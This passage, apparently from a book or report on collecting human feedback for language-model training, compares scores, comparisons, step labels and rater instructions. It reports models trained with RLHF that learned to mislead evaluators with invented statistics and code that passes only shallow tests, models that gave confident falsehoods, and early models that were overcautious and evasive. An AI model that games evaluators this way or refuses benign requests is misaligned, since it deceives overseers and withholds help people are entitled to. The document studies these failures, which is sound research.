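When the researchers asked raters for their reasons, they found that those who compared answers had weighed qualities differently from those who scored them separately. In one example, raters comparing two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while raters scoring them separately marked the denser one down. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which density raised scores and accuracy decided comparisons. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that either method consistently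 rewards dense answers.

Neither a score nor a comparison is always the better judgement. A scorer sees one response, as a chatbot user normally does. But that response may leave out something the user later needs, and a rater would notice the omission only by comparing the response with another.

The form of feedback also affected how good the trained system looked. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, had Alpaca write 64 responses to each new prompt, and used each reward model to pick the best. People then judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the score-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate from 33.9% to 39.2%, and the comparison-trained one raised it to 45.1%. When they scored answers separately, the score-trained model raised the win rate by 5 points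 and the comparison-trained one by 4.3. The comparison dataset had nearly twice as many labels, so the experiment doesn't fairly compare the two forms. Still, a developer who trains and tests with comparisons may get a more flattering result than scores would give.

### Scores and preferences on the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* gives a more closely matched comparison, because the same raters both scored the responses and chose between them. They scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then picked the better response, said how much better it was and explained why. Three to five raters were assigned to each pair.

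Before training, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair. They removed the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the procedure selects labels that agree.

The preferences tracked the helpfulness scores closely, with a correlation of 0.90, but added detail. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The researchers then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts with one better and one worse response to each:

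| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores, squared error | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with a margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of feedback matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in it, and that scores and preferences work best together. The differences between methods are small and come from one dataset and one base model, so the order of the top few could easily change with another dataset or base model. The raters also gave their scores just before choosing, which probably made their choices more consistent with the scores than separate raters' choices would have been.

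The choice of loss made almost no difference to the finished language model. The researchers trained models on the preferences using DPO with the ordinary, margin and weighted losses. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the three models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Switching from DPO to online reinforcement learning mattered far more. The best model trained that way, which used the combined reward model, scored 85.0.

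Training on raters' written reasons didn't improve the reward model either in this small dataset. A model trained to write the raters' explanation before naming a winner scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained to name only the winner scored 90.0. Explanations can still help a developer find out what raters noticed.

### Thumbs up or down

A thumbs up or down is the simplest score. The rater reads one response and marks it good or bad. This takes little effort, and people can do it while using a product. But a thumbs down doesn't show what would have been better, and a strict rater may reject answers that a lenient one accepts.

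DPO can't use these labels directly, because it needs two responses to the same prompt. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only one. Let s be β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), the same measure that DPO uses of how much training has raised a response's probability. KTO compares s with a reference level, z, estimated from the model's average change. Leaving out optional weights for the two kinds of label, the losses are:

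- thumbs up: 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − z)))
- thumbs down: 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−(z − s)))

If s is 2 above z, the loss is 0.12 for a response that raters liked and 0.88 for one they disliked. Training therefore raises the probability of liked responses and lowers that of disliked ones. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss flattens out when a label strongly contradicts the model, so an accidental click has less influence, but so does a correct label on a response that the model badly misjudges. In 2026, Lambert still listed KTO among the alternatives that developers have explored less than ordinary preferences.

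Yes/no labels also work well alongside comparisons. For Llama 2, Meta added a term to the safety reward model's loss that used raters' safe and unsafe labels. The share of unsafe responses that the reward model caught rose from 73% to 90%, while its accuracy on comparisons rose by less than a point. When evaluating InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors answered 11 yes/no questions about individual responses, including whether an answer made something up or broke an explicit constraint. Unlike an overall preference, labels like these can show what has improved.

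### Marking sentences, marking steps and editing

A long answer can be mostly good but contain one dangerous error, and a single label for the whole answer doesn't show where the error is. In 2023, Zeqiu Wu and colleagues asked raters to mark passages that were irrelevant or factually wrong, and to note missing information. They trained separate reward models for the different types of problem, so the language model could receive a penalty at the faulty sentence instead of one score at the end. With this method, the developer has to store the position and type of each mark and decide how heavily each type should count.

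Rating each step suits mathematics because one mistake can invalidate everything after it. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had raters mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. A reward model trained on such labels is called a process reward model. In its simplest form, it estimates the probability, p, that a step is correct. The loss is −log p when the rater approved the step and −log(1 − p) when the rater rejected it. To score a whole solution, the developer can multiply the probabilities. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60, but if one of them falls to 0.10, the product is about 0.06. The model can also give a low score to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

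The drawback of marking each step is the labour, since raters have to follow all the reasoning, which in advanced mathematics requires experts. Step marks are most useful where the reasoning matters and no program can check the result. Lambert describes fine-grained marks and written criticism as richer signals that have received less attention because they are more complicated to collect.

Raters can also improve a response by editing it. For Llama 3, raters could edit the response they had chosen. The developers then ranked the edited version above the chosen response and the chosen response above the rejected one. This ranking provides three pairs for the ordinary loss, and the model can also be trained to imitate the edited text. Editing is especially useful when both original responses are poor. However, it takes longer than choosing a response, and some good raters don't write well.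 The edited text may also include phrases that the model would rarely produce itself, so preference training alone may not teach it to write them.

### Choosing a form for the task

For tone, humour and general style, a comparison is usually the best starting point. Also asking raters how strongly they prefer the response they chose adds little work, provided the instructions define each level. Even if the answers aren't used in the training loss, they help the developer find and inspect close calls. Rankings suit short responses and tasks where good prompts are scarce. When prompts are plentiful, comparisons across many of them will probably teach the model about a wider range of situations.

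A developer needs a score or a yes/no label for each answer to decide whether it is good enough to use, as when filtering examples, checking hard constraints or finding unsafe responses. More detailed marks are worthwhile for long factual answers and proofs if raters can reliably identify the errors. Having raters edit answers is worth the extra effort when the model rarely gives a good one. A thumbs up or down is reasonable when the developer can get only one quick reaction to each response.

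The developer also needs to be ready to train on the data it buys. Lambert warns that human data often goes stale if it doesn't fit the existing training code, and says even a smaller contract costs around $500,000. A sensible first step is to collect both scores and choices for a few hundred items, with some raters making the same choices twice as a control. If scores and choices disagree more than repeated choices do, the developer can read the items where they disagree and decide which judgement the model should learn before paying for the full set.

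## Defining a good answer when raters cannot check everything

Raters need to know what makes one answer better than another, whatever form their judgement takes. A developer who asks only for "the better answer" leaves each rater to decide how to weigh a factual error against a clear explanation. Raters also work quickly, so qualities they can see at a glance influence their judgements more than qualities they would have to check.

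In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured what raters weigh when they choose their own criteria. One group of crowdworkers gave overall scores from 1 to 5 to 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A separate group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic or stating something false. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the prompt also lowered it, but much less.

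The likely reason is that anyone can see that a model has refused, while finding a false statement may mean looking something up. Agreement between raters was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The analysis can't distinguish raters who missed an error from raters who noticed it and didn't mind. The people marking the errors also missed some.

Correctness still matters to people. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025), Li, Ganti and colleagues studied votes on models' explanations for about 1,400 questions, mostly in mathematics and logic. The researchers and three language models scored explanations on 12 qualities, and the researchers estimated which qualities best predicted the winner. With four sets of scores and two datasets, they had eight lists of the five strongest predictors. Correctness was in all eight, and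 plausibility, which they defined as sounding right "regardless of truth", was in five. Correct explanations usually sound right too, so correlations like these can't show how often people chose an explanation only because it was believable.

### Summaries that copied

Naming criteria doesn't always settle which answer is best. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues told raters that a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and that a bad one included information that wasn't in the text. Raters had to pick the best of four summaries, which often had different faults, and the instructions did not rank the faults. The researchers also found the choice hard. Two of them picked the same Reddit summary 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

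The models trained only on these choices mostly copied whole sentences, which did make their summaries accurate. The researchers read 30 summaries of each kind from each model and counted those that made only claims supported by the source:

| Model | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate human summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then raters' choices | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
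| Raters' choices only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models that did more paraphrasing often swapped people's names or combined separate sentences into something false. So the trained model did learn to be accurate, but at the expense of the other things a summary should do. Raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its author's summary by 97% to 3%. They also preferred the first three sentences to the trained model's summary 55% of the time for Reddit posts and 60% of the time for news articles.

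The raters' choices often differed from what the researchers wanted. A researcher and a rater picked the same Reddit summary only 38% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 46%, but its appendix lists that figure as the agreement between two raters.) The researchers collected labels continuously while the model trained, so by the time they identified a careless rater, some of that person's choices had already gone into the reward model.

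### What OpenAI changed the following year

Several of the same researchers tried again with Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them and only then wrote instructions for a larger group. The new instructions listed six qualities, with more weight on those nearer the top:

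1. Essence: whether the summary represents the post well.
2. Clarity.
3. Accuracy.
4. Purpose: whether it does the same job as the post, such as asking for advice.
5. Conciseness.
6. Style.

New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were too slow or disagreed too often with the researchers did not continue. The rest could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours and occasionally in video calls. The researchers also collected labels in large batches, which gave them time to check the labels before training a model on them.

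They also changed the task so that raters read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean before seeing the post. Someone who has just read the post can fill in what a vague summary leaves out, often without noticing, which an ordinary reader of the summary can't do.

The two papers' agreement figures aren't directly comparable, because raters in the second paper chose between two summaries instead of four. One way to adjust for this is to subtract the agreement expected by chance from each figure, then divide by the difference between perfect agreement and chance. A score of 0 then means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

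| Study | Chance | Researcher and rater | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues (Reddit) | 25% | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
| Stiennon and colleagues (Reddit) | 50% | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) |

In the first project, raters agreed with researchers far less than researchers agreed with one another, while in the second the two rates were about equal, within a margin of error of a few points. The 77% comes from one set of comparisons on which the researchers had done the most labelling themselves. For the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimated agreement of 73%, ranging from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest pairs to 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

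Raters preferred summaries from one of the new models, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Part of the gain came from the new models writing longer summaries, but a version with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65% of comparisons after an adjustment for length.

These results don't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the researchers also used larger models, started from one that had already learned to summarise, removed poor posts and very short summaries from the dataset, and altered the training algorithm. The ratings of summaries that simply copied a post's opening sentences are better evidence that raters were judging differently. Raters had overwhelmingly favoured these summaries in 2019, but in the new project they did poorly on Reddit posts. The filtering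 may account for some of that change, because it improved the human summaries they were compared with.

On news articles, raters still preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 out of 7. The researchers examined 20 cases of strong preference and mostly agreed with the raters. The reference summaries came from highlights on news sites, written for people who had already seen the headline. Of the 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. Raters who prefer copied text may therefore be taking a lazy shortcut or judging soundly, and a developer has to read the examples to find out which.

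Ranking the criteria didn't settle every conflict between them. In one post, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress and about her bridal party. One summary mentioned the bridal party but also said she was having doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not quite said. The other said only that she might turn into "a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but missed most of the post. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second.

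To evaluate finished models, the researchers asked raters for separate scores from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A summary with even a small unsupported statement could get at most 5 for accuracy, and one with a substantial unsupported statement got 4. Separate scores let raters mark a summary down for a false claim and still give it credit for covering the post well. The models trained on feedback beat the imitation models on all four scores, with the largest gain in coverage.

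### The limits of telling raters to value honesty

Summaries are relatively easy to check because the rater has the source and it is short. Chatbot users ask about anything, and the rater often has no source to check the answer against.

Bai and colleagues think their reminder to crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful probably explains why Anthropic's models improved somewhat on tests of honesty. But the workers often preferred responses with dead links. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, yet they noted that a dead link is probably one of the easiest falsehoods to expose. Raters only had to click on the links, which many evidently didn't do, and a response with a link looks better researched than one without.

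The reward model had a similar weakness. When researchers tested it on separate comparisons in which one answer was known to be better, it chose correctly 86% of the time. In the three cases where it was confidently wrong, the better answer admitted ignorance and the worse one was polished but misleading. For a question about how American presidential elections work, it strongly preferred an answer that put the total number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250 (the true figures are 538 and 270) over an apology and a suggestion to use Google. Part of the failure may have occurred because researchers wrote both answers by hand, while the reward model had learned from model-written text. Still, the reward model could learn about such errors only from choices in which raters had caught them.

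Raters who are told to value honesty can mark down a falsehood they notice, but the instruction doesn't help them notice it. Bai and colleagues suspected that other methods might teach a model honesty better than human feedback does, since many sources of truth don't depend on anybody's judgement.

### Confident wording and missed errors

The tone of an answer affects what errors raters find. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write some answers cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the subject, and others with authority. Raters didn't see these instructions. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rate.

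Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. Crowdworkers thought cautious answers had more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers were often shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. The comparison leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% when models were told to be cautious. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not a neutral standard, because they knew what they were testing.

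Assertive answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Raters may like confidence, or better answers may tend to sound more confident.

A simple calculation shows how missed errors reach the trained model. Suppose a rater compares a correct, cautious answer with a confident one that contains a mistake. The rater spots the mistake with probability c and then picks the correct answer. Otherwise the rater goes by tone and picks the confident answer with probability p. The chance that the correct answer wins is

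c + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Suppose raters always choose the correct answer when they spot the mistake in the other one, but choose the wrong answer 70% of the time when they miss it (p = 70%). They then have to spot the mistake at least 29% of the time for the correct answer to win at least half the comparisons. If they spot it only 20% of the time, the correct answer wins 44%, and a reward model fitted to those choices scores the wrong answer 0.24 points higher. Training enlarges the effect of this small gap. With the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.1, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would give the wrong one 92% of the time at the optimum.

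Hosking and colleagues have preliminary evidence of such an effect. At the same level of perceived quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which learned from preference scores by a different method. The two models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, so the comparison can't show that RLHF caused the difference.

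### Training towards approval

A stronger test compares the same model before and after training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test on two small models of about 7 billion parameters, one for reading comprehension and one for programming.

The reading model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right, and could consult the passage. The programming model wrote solutions to difficult problems. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each solution and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and no rater knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

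These time limits applied to the people judging the results, but the rewards used in training came from other sources. For reading, the researchers trained one reward model on judgements people made without a time limit, and another on general votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This rule predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively.

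| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the models' answers barely more correct, if at all. With the first reward, people did worse than chance at judging the trained model's answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. People accepted the model's wrong answers to these questions much more often after training.

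Changes in the model's answers may explain this. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and some relied on selective quotations or invented evidence. In one wrong answer about academic publishing, it made up economic statistics, and the person judging it cited them as a reason to agree.

The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions. People found the code hard to follow and relied on running tests, but faulty programs often passed all the tests people wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests but every test a student tried, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

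Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. People spent as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, and in programming they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. The result was not due to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the reward, made more mistakes when judging the trained models' answers. Most importantly, when the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the answers became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was what the rewards measured.

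A model doesn't have to intend to deceive for this to happen, because training makes approved answers more common whether people approve of them for being right or for being persuasive. The size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. The study used small models on two tasks, and evaluators had three minutes, while most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read a passage of some 5,000 tokens. The researchers did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so they can't say how much more time or more skill would have helped.

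### Separate labels, experts and time

A separate accuracy label stops a rater from letting a pleasant style make up for a false claim. But raters find it difficult to judge accuracy on its own. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. The instructions said to judge factual claims regardless of the prompt, so the answer's obvious irrelevance should not have counted as a factual error, but raters reported more factual errors in these answers. They seem to have formed a poor overall impression and let it affect their judgment of accuracy.

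People disagree about errors even when they have a source to compare against. For *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test looked for factual errors in summaries. Agreement on whether a summary contained any error was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.56 for information that the source didn't contain, but only 0.19 for information that the summary distorted. A rater can spot an addition just by noticing that it isn't in the source, but has to work out exactly what the source claimed to spot a distortion.

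Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters to describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction. This makes the raters' work easier to check, because two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still each accept that the other has found a real one. For long answers and proofs, raters can also mark the faulty sentence or step.

Expertise helps only if it fits the task. Wen and colleagues studied experienced readers and programmers with money at stake, and the trained models still misled them. Discussion between experts may be more useful. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons when working separately, depending on the difficulty, and on about 95% after discussion, though some of that gain could come from one person giving way to another. Collecting several independent labels takes less work than discussion.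 Taking the most common choice of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but it tripled the labelling, and the researchers usually preferred to label more pairs once each.

The value of more time is clearest in how researchers establish correct answers. For the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, the accepted answers came from three to five people working without a time limit. A developer can't do that for every comparison, but could do it for a sample, or for subjects where mistakes matter most. Sources help raters if they also have time to read around the quoted passage, since the trained reading model could support a wrong answer with a genuine quotation. Software can check some things before a rater sees the response, such as whether a link opens or a program runs.

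### Critiques written by a model

Another approach is to have a language model look for mistakes and show them to the rater. Checking a suspected mistake is usually easier than finding one, because the rater knows where to look.

OpenAI built a system of this kind for code, called CriticGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to critique code from real assistant tasks. For code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the models' critiques to those written by humans 63% of the time. That figure measures human preference, and a critique can be persuasive without being right. Bug counts are more direct evidence, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", even though the critics had been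 trained on code and most of those tasks didn't involve any.

The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject a good answer. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

Both effects matter for training. In the earlier example, raters spotted the confident answer's mistake 20% of the time, and the model ended up giving the wrong answer in 92% of cases. If a critic helped raters spot the mistake 40% of the time, the correct answer would win 58% of comparisons, and at the optimum the model would give it 96% of the time. But if invented faults also led raters to reject the correct answer in another 20% of comparisons, it would win only 52%, and the model would give it 69% of the time.

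## Telling raters what to do when helpfulness and safety conflict

A rater who has checked every fact in two answers may still not know which to prefer, because the more useful answer can also be the more harmful one. If a user asks how burglars open locked doors, a more detailed answer would help both a novelist and a burglar. The developer can give raters a rule for weighing usefulness against harm, or collect separate judgements of each and weigh them itself.

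### OpenAI's rule for InstructGPT

OpenAI published part of the instructions its contractors followed when they evaluated InstructGPT's answers. The instructions define three qualities:

| Quality | Meaning | Some of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Follows the user's intention and helps with the task | Answers the question the user meant to ask; asks for clarification if the request is too confusing; doesn't ramble |
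| Truthful | Gives accurate information and doesn't mislead | Adds nothing to a summary that the source lacks; corrects a false premise |
| Harmless | Causes no physical, psychological or social harm, and no damage to property, the environment or institutions | Doesn't denigrate groups of people; gives no bad practical advice; contains sexual or violent material only if the user asked for it |

For most tasks, contractors had to rate the more truthful and harmless answer above the more helpful one. They were to prefer the more helpful answer only if three conditions all held:

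1. It was much more helpful.
2. It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task did not seem to be in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

If two answers were about equally helpful but had different faults, contractors considered which answer was more likely to harm the end user. If they couldn't tell, they marked a tie.

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of mould in a shower. Answer A explains what to buy, how long to leave it on and how to keep the mould from returning, but exaggerates how long the result will last. Answer B says only to buy a mould remover and follow the label. A wins because it is much more helpful, its exaggeration is minor and cleaning a shower is not high-stakes. If A also recommended mixing bleach with vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas, B would win because A's flaw would no longer be minor. B would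 also win if the user had asked about a skin infection and A had slightly exaggerated how well a cream works, because medical advice is high-stakes.

The instructions don't define "much" or "slightly", so two contractors could agree about every fault in an answer and still rank it differently.

### A different priority during training

Contractors used this rule for the final evaluation. When they labelled the training data, OpenAI had asked them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues write that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about", but that putting them first in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. One difficulty was deciding when the model should refuse. Different applications carry different risks, and a model trained to refuse some requests might start refusing innocent ones.

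The reward model therefore learned different priorities from those people used to judge the finished model. InstructGPT's behaviour fits the priority used in training. In most cases it followed the user's instructions even when that could cause harm. When prompted to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but this advantage disappeared without the prompt. When told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3 models of the same size.

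The priority can't explain everything about the model, though. OpenAI didn't train a second version with the order reversed, so nobody knows how different it would have been. Only about 7% of the prompts in the ranking data contained sensitive material, so helpfulness and harmlessness probably conflicted in few of the rankings. That may be why contractors applying the stricter rule still preferred the largest version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. InstructGPT also became more truthful, even though truthfulness did not come first in training. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

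Ouyang and colleagues suspected that another instruction had a more direct effect. They had told contractors to reward humility about what can be known, and thought the contractors may have favoured hedged answers as a result. This could explain why InstructGPT sometimes claimed that a simple question had no single answer when one was fairly clear from the context. The researchers didn't test this explanation by removing the instruction.

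### Anthropic's question about the more harmful answer

Anthropic's early models had nearly the opposite problem. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgements in separate tasks. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with a crime such as bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. In both tasks, the conversation continued from the response they picked.

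The researchers chose this design to let crowdworkers fully explore how the model might fail, which also suited their other research on harmful behaviour. For training, they treated the response the worker had not picked as the better one. But because each conversation continued from the more harmful response, it tended to get worse as it went on. The model could learn from this data what to avoid, but after the first exchange it could not learn how to give a sophisticated reply to a harmful request.

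Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained the models too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. A model could probably score very well on provocative prompts just by recognising them and saying something like "I can't answer that." The models' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range.

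An invented example shows why missing comparisons matter. Suppose a model starts out complying with a harmful request 65% of the time, refusing flatly 30% of the time, and refusing with an explanation and a safe alternative 5% of the time. If raters never compare the two kinds of refusal, the reward model might score both 3 points above compliance. With the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.1, training to the optimum removes almost all the compliance but keeps the refusals in their original six-to-one ratio, so the model refuses flatly 86% of the time. If raters had compared the refusals and the reward model had learned to score the refusal with an explanation and alternative 1 point higher, the trained model would give that refusal more than 99.9% of the time.

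Bai and colleagues also measured how much the two kinds of data conflicted. They trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, in mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness data. Those trained on only one kind did significantly worse than chance on the other, probably because the response that gives a provocative user what they want is often the harmful one.

Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data could do well on both, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model but only 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that the models may first classify the request and then score the response accordingly. The experiment may have made this easier than in practice, because crowdworkers wrote the two sets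 of prompts for opposite purposes, while a user's question about locks could belong to either set.

The researchers used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning to make the models less evasive, but this only partly worked. When asked who the most beautiful person is, a later model still replied that it had no criteria for deciding and no opinion on subjective matters. By adjusting the balance of training, the researchers could produce models that avoided sensitive subjects almost entirely or models that nearly always engaged with them, which is reasonable evidence that the balance affected evasiveness. Their explanation of how the "more harmful" question contributed is plausible, but they did not train a comparison model on data from the opposite question.

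They recommended that other developers ask workers to pick the better response instead. But in early versions of the task, some workers found it confusing to pick the less harmful response while trying to provoke harmful ones, which often led to errors in the data. Clearer instructions might help. Developers could also have one person write the provocative messages and another judge the responses, although this means paying two people to read each conversation.

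### Judging one rule at a time

DeepMind divided the work differently for Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions and can search the web for evidence. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) split the goals of being helpful, correct and harmless into 23 short rules. One prohibits threatening statements, and another prohibits financial advice but allows answers to general questions about investment.

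Each participant in the safety task saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then reported whether they had succeeded. In a separate task, raters read a conversation and picked the best of several replies, which continued the conversation. The researchers trained one reward model to predict whether a reply broke a given rule and others to predict which reply raters would prefer. They then used both kinds of score in reinforcement learning.

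This design avoids some of Anthropic's difficulties. Participants don't have to reward good behaviour while trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the preference task gives the model examples of good replies. Evasive replies can also count against the model, because the helpfulness rules include answering the user's questions.

Participants got the trained model to break the rule they were testing in 8% of conversations, less often than with versions that relied only on a written prompt. Raters also preferred the trained model's replies to those of the prompted versions. Separate rules let a developer see which kind of failure is common and collect more data on it, which a general "harmful" label doesn't allow.

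While developing InstructGPT, OpenAI asked contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because the contractors had to speculate about how people would use the text. A toxic passage could be harmful in a chatbot but useful for training a toxicity detector. OpenAI instead asked about more specific features, such as whether the text contained violence or denigrated a protected group.

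Even with specific rules, Sparrow's raters sometimes disagreed about whether it had broken one. A model can follow all 23 rules and still do harm that none of them covers, and Glaese and colleagues write that the list would need substantial expansion before real-world use. They also found that their training could make the model follow the rules better while amplifying unfair differences in how it treated social groups. Raters judging one conversation at a time are unlikely to notice a pattern that appears only across many.

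### Combining separate scores

For Llama 2, Meta collected separate helpfulness and safety comparisons and trained a reward model on each, because a single reward model had difficulty learning both. During reinforcement learning, Meta used only the safety score for prompts it had marked as safety-related and for any response whose safety score fell below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. It used the helpfulness score for everything else. With this rule, Meta decided how much danger a useful answer could justify instead of leaving that decision to raters.

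OpenAI combined the scores differently when it trained GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned to either comply with or refuse a request, based largely on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts to o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same technical details about igniting firework material from a distance. The model fully answered the more technically worded prompt and refused the blunter one.

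OpenAI's newer method, safe-completion training, focuses on whether the answer itself is safe. Under the company's revised policy on wrongdoing, the main test is whether a response would make harm materially easier. A model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work but no detailed instructions. If the user clearly states an intention to hurt someone, the model should politely refuse, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

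Training first teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1. A response with a serious violation gets 0 for safety, and one with a minor violation gets a score in between. A response can score well for helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by giving a good reason for refusing and suggesting something useful instead.

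Suppose a user asks how thieves steal a particular car, and the reward models score three responses. The table compares three ways of combining the scores: a simple average, Llama 2's rule, and OpenAI's product.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Average | Llama 2, safety prompt | Llama 2, other prompt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
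| General overview with advice on prevention | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Full instructions | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All three methods rank the overview at or near the top, but they score the other responses differently. With an average, the full instructions score nearly as high as the flat refusal, and would beat even the overview if helpfulness had a weight above about 77%. On a prompt marked as safety-related, Llama 2's rule gives the flat refusal and the overview the same score, so training doesn't encourage useful answers unless the safety reward model happens to score them higher. The product is zero for the instructions and low for the flat refusal, but the results still depend on how the developer scores minor violations. A response with 0.5 for safety and 1.0 for helpfulness would get 0.5, well above the refusal.

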